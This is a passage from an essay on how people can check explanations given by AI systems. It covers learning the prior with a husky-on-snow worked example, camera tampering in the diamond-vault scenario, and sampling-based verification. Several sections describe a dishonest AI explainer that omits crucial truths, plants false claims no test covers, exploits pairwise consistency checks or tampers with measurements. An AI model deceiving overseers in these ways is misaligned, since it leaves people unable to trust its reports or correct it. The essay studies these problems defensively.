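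Suitable questions may also be hard to find. A commenter could think of many questions that a machine can generate by the million and people can't understand, such as whether the 2,356th number describing a complicated system will exceed 21.783 at a certain moment. But the commenter struggled to think of any that someone could then put into words people would understand. The design also assumes that the explainer won't manipulate the learner's mind in some more drastic way.

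### Explanations that help people predict

An examiner who has a record of what happened can use it as her answer key instead of the explainer's beliefs. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed searching for background material that helps people predict known cases accurately, and then having people use it where nobody knows the answer. He was worried that a neural network that fits past cases perfectly may handle unfamiliar ones in a way that no sensible person would.

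Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, gives a simpler version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. In her example, people who know nothing about dog breeds have to label new photographs. They also have a set of correctly labelled photographs. All the huskies in the labelled set are standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. A network might learn to label a dog a husky when the bottom half of the picture has a lot of white in it. This rule would work on every labelled photograph but fail on the huskies on grass.

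Barnes would instead search for a guidebook that helps people label the photographs. The search looks for the guidebook Z with the highest score:

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how probable people think the guidebook is before they test it. P(y | x, Z) is the probability someone would assign to the correct label y for photograph x if they took the guidebook as true. The score is log Prior(Z) plus the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all the labelled photographs, so a guidebook scores well if it is plausible and leads people to the right labels. Because people can't read every guidebook and label every photograph, models trained to imitate their judgements do most of this work.

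The table shows how the score would work for 100 labelled photographs, with invented numbers and natural logarithms.

| Guidebook | Prior | Probability given to each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like" | 0.1 | 0.90 | −2.3 − 10.5 = −12.8 |
| "Huskies are the dogs on snow" | 0.0001 | 0.90 | −9.2 − 10.5 = −19.7 |
| The snow rule, if readers find snow easier to recognise | 0.0001 | 0.97 | −9.2 − 3.0 = −12.3 |

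In the first two rows, both guidebooks predict the labels equally well, so the more plausible one wins. In the last row, the silly rule wins narrowly because it is easier to apply, and its margin would grow with more photographs of the same kind. So human judgement of what is plausible can protect us from a bad explanation only if the known cases don't favour that explanation too strongly. Adding one labelled photograph of a husky on grass could help more than adding a hundred of huskies on snow.

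Once the search has found the best guidebook, people use it to label a random sample of the new photographs. A model trained on those labels then labels the rest. The model doesn't have to extend a rule to an unfamiliar kind of case, because people have already done that for photographs from the same collection.

### Why nobody had made this work

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes said she didn't think they had a version of the method that would work. One difficulty is that, to compete, the method would have to be nearly as easy as training a network, and searching through long texts is much harder. Another is that someone who reads a few pages of background won't predict as well as someone who has spent years practising on the data.

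The guidebook could be longer, perhaps a whole library, with AI systems finding the relevant passages or debating what they imply. But people would have to judge how plausible the library is without being able to read it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* examines why this is hard. If a library makes 1,000 unrelated claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about one in 23,000. If the claims are related, people would need to know how, but they can think about only a few claims at a time.

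Judging claims in pairs isn't enough to tell whether they can all be true together. Suppose we roll a four-sided die and consider the claims "it's 1 or 2", "it's 1 or 3" and "it's 1 or 4". Any two are both true a quarter of the time, when the die shows 1, and then the third is true as well. If we replace the last claim with "it's 2 or 3", any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true. Someone who checked only how often each pair is true couldn't tell the two sets apart, and a dishonest AI system could exploit this.

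The search might also find a guidebook that teaches nothing. Barnes points out in the interview that the instruction "copy the output of this big neural network" would do very well on the known cases. People who followed it would label the photographs correctly without learning anything about dogs, and we would again be trusting the network on new cases. The search therefore works only if people give such an instruction a very low prior and a better guidebook exists.

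For some subjects, there may be no guidebook that fits into words. Barnes thinks it would be hopeless to write out what AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned. She suggests that the guidebook could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part does, so that people could see whether its husky detector responds to ears and fur or to snow. The notes would have to be correct, and clear enough for a person to follow. Christiano came to a similar view about a year after his original post, when he wrote in the comments that Z, his name for the guidebook, would probably have to resemble the structure of the network itself.

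Even if the search succeeded, testing a random sample would show only that the final model is right on average. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a model that learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a disastrous answer to each question. If N is 1,000, there is a 90% chance that the model gives no disastrous answer during training, and a 63% chance that it gives at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method doesn't solve this problem.

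### Where the right answers come from

Christiano's answer key is better than Armstrong's because the explainer didn't write it. But he has no key for new cases, so he has to rely on people's sense of what is plausible. To go further, an examiner has to find out which answers she can get independently of the explainer.

| Source of the answer | Does it depend on the explainer? | What it can settle | What can go wrong |
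|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer | Yes | Any question the explainer will answer | Learner and explainer may share the same mistake |
| A proof checker | No, if other people wrote it and run it | Statements in a formal language | The statement may not mean what people think it means |
| An experiment | No, if the examiner chooses it and carries it out | Anything that someone can safely try | The experiment may not separate rival explanations |
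| Later events | No, if the explainer can't affect the events or the measurements | Predictions about a particular time | The answer may come too late to be useful |

The conditions in the second column are easy to overlook. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) describes an imaginary vault where an AI system protects a diamond and the owner uses cameras to check that the diamond is still there. But if someone has tampered with the cameras, they could go on showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. If the owner asks the system what will happen and then checks the cameras, they provide an independent answer only if the system can't interfere with them. Similarly, a system that trades shares may be able to make its own forecast of share prices come true, so the prices may not be an independent check on the forecast.

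An examiner can make some use of the explainer's answers by checking a sample. She could have it answer 1,000 questions in advance, then pick 59 of the answers at random and check them by experiment. If all 59 are right, she can trust nearly all of the 1,000, by the same calculation as for a learner's answers. This works only if she could have checked any of the 1,000.

The examiner can't extend the result to questions that nobody can check. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* explains that training may produce a system that gives whichever answer will score best. That is the true answer when people can check it, and otherwise the answer that seems most plausible to them. Such a system would be right on every question the examiner could mark, but she couldn't infer from this that its other answers were true.

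In ethics, it is hard to see what an independent answer would look like. Suppose an AI system explains why we should care about people in the distant future as much as about people alive today. An examiner can test whether a learner can apply this principle to a new case and notices when it conflicts with his other views. She can also check the facts in the argument. But no proof checker, experiment or later event can establish whether the principle is right. The examiner can test whether the learner understands the argument without deciding whether its conclusion is true, as she could with Ptolemy's system.

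We will eventually see how a long-run strategy turned out, but that may be fifty years after someone has to choose it, and we will never see how the rejected plan would have turned out. Past cases can help, but few are close parallels, and the explainer may have chosen which ones to mention.

*Training AI to do alignment research* expects the same difficulty with research on how to make AI safe. It gives the example of 2021, when people were confused about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right about how fast AI would take off. An AI system could likewise make reasonable points that nobody knows how to assess. The essay doesn't consider this hopeless, and suggests training AI systems to improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers can and to report their findings as accurately as top experts do. That might well produce better explainers, but an examiner would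 be relying on the training having worked, and she couldn't confirm that in these subjects by marking the answers.

### What a pass can't rule out

A learner may answer every question correctly and still be misled, because the explainer chose which truths to tell her. She might know how much a plan would reduce cancer in each age group without knowing that it would kill the patients. Checking her answers against a good answer key wouldn't reveal the omission, since every statement she has learned is true.

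Armstrong (2017) returned to the problem in *Understanding the important facts*, four months after proposing the exam. He suggests that someone understands the important facts about a possible world if no short statement that improved her understanding would radically change her view of how good that world is. In his example, the AI system's description leaves out that everyone there is under the influence of "brain slugs".

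He saw that a true statement can also make something look as bad as possible. The system might add that brain slugs are a popular kind of hat in which people store their backup memories. He therefore weakened the condition to allow a short true statement to change her mind, provided that further true statements would change it back.

This protects a learner from unfair alarm, but it could also let an explainer reassure her unfairly. Even if the world really is terrible, some true and soothing fact may restore her good opinion of it. An examiner could apply the idea more simply by asking a rival AI system, or a well-informed critic, for the true statement most likely to change the learner's mind, and then telling it to the learner. If the learner gives up her view, the explanation left out something that mattered to her. If she keeps it, the examiner has learned only that this critic couldn't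 change her mind.

A pass also can't rule out a false belief that the explainer taught along with a real skill. The pendulum rule happened to fail outside the range of the test, but a dishonest explainer could deliberately teach something false that the test doesn't cover. Suppose an AI system teaches doctors how a new drug acts on the heart, and they become much better at choosing the dose. It also tells them, falsely, that the drug has no harmful effects after thirty years. Nobody can test this yet, so it isn't among the questions, and 59 or even 10,000 right answers about doses wouldn't expose it. The doctors' success would probably make them more confident in the false claim too.

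The doctors' examiner should therefore list the claims in the explanation that no question tested, and trust them no more than if the doctors had heard them from a stranger. If there are many such claims, or if one would do great harm if it were false, a high score should not reassure her.

Finally, some of what the explainer knows may be impossible for people to learn. Barnes gives an example in the interview. After seeing many physics problems, an AI system may have found that arguments about energy work better than arguments about forces for a certain kind of problem. Its only reason might be that this has worked before, and it may not have kept the examples. A person can adopt the habit, but there is no explanation to understand. An AI system that predicts protein shapes may rely on millions of such habits, too many for a person to learn.

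Armstrong's exam would tend to hide this limit. The invigilator has to put each question into words the learner can understand, so ideas that nobody can put into such words will have little effect on her results. She could do very well on the part of a subject that people can learn, and the examiner wouldn't know how much was missing. The examiner could get a rough idea by comparing the learner's predictions with the explainer's on the same future events. If the explainer is right 95% of the time and the best-taught learners never exceed 70%, either the explanation is poor or people can't grasp some of what the explainer knows, and the examiner can't tell which from the scores alone.

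### Accepting only checkable claims

An examiner might ignore the explanations of an AI system she doesn't trust and accept only claims she can check independently. She would take the factors of 8,051 or a verified proof, but not an account of why a policy is wise. The great advantage of this rule over any exam is that it doesn't depend on the explainer's motives or persuasiveness.

The policy doesn't protect her from selection. The claim "This plan will reduce cancer" can be checked, and it would pass even if the plan killed the patients. She therefore has to choose the questions herself and ask about everything she cares about. That brings back Armstrong's problem, because she may not know what to ask. The policy also requires a check that is safe to carry out, which rules out giving people a drug to find out whether it is poisonous.

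She would also give up a lot. She could use the Riemann hypothesis but would refuse any help in understanding it. She would learn almost nothing about ethics or long-run strategy from a system that might know far more than she does. If it warned her of a danger that nobody could confirm in time, she would have to ignore the warning. She may also be at a competitive disadvantage. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano worries that AI systems able to use information that people can't check will outcompete systems that can't use it, so cautious people could lose influence to reckless ones.

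The strictest version also rules out a useful way of checking. Someone who understands a proposed explanation can work out what else would have to be true, and some of those consequences may be checkable even if the explanation isn't. A doctor who understands how the drug is supposed to act on the heart can predict its effect on a patient with an unusual heartbeat, and then see whether the prediction holds. If she had accepted only the recommended doses, she wouldn't have thought to check this patient.

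It therefore seems better to let people hear explanations but restrict what they do because of them. They can use an explanation freely to decide what to investigate. Before they take a step they can't reverse, they should confirm the claims that step depends on without the explainer's help. When nobody can confirm those claims, as with a fifty-year strategy, they can prefer steps they could undo if the explanation turned out to be false. This will sometimes mean passing up a better plan, and the loss will be greatest when the explainer was honest.
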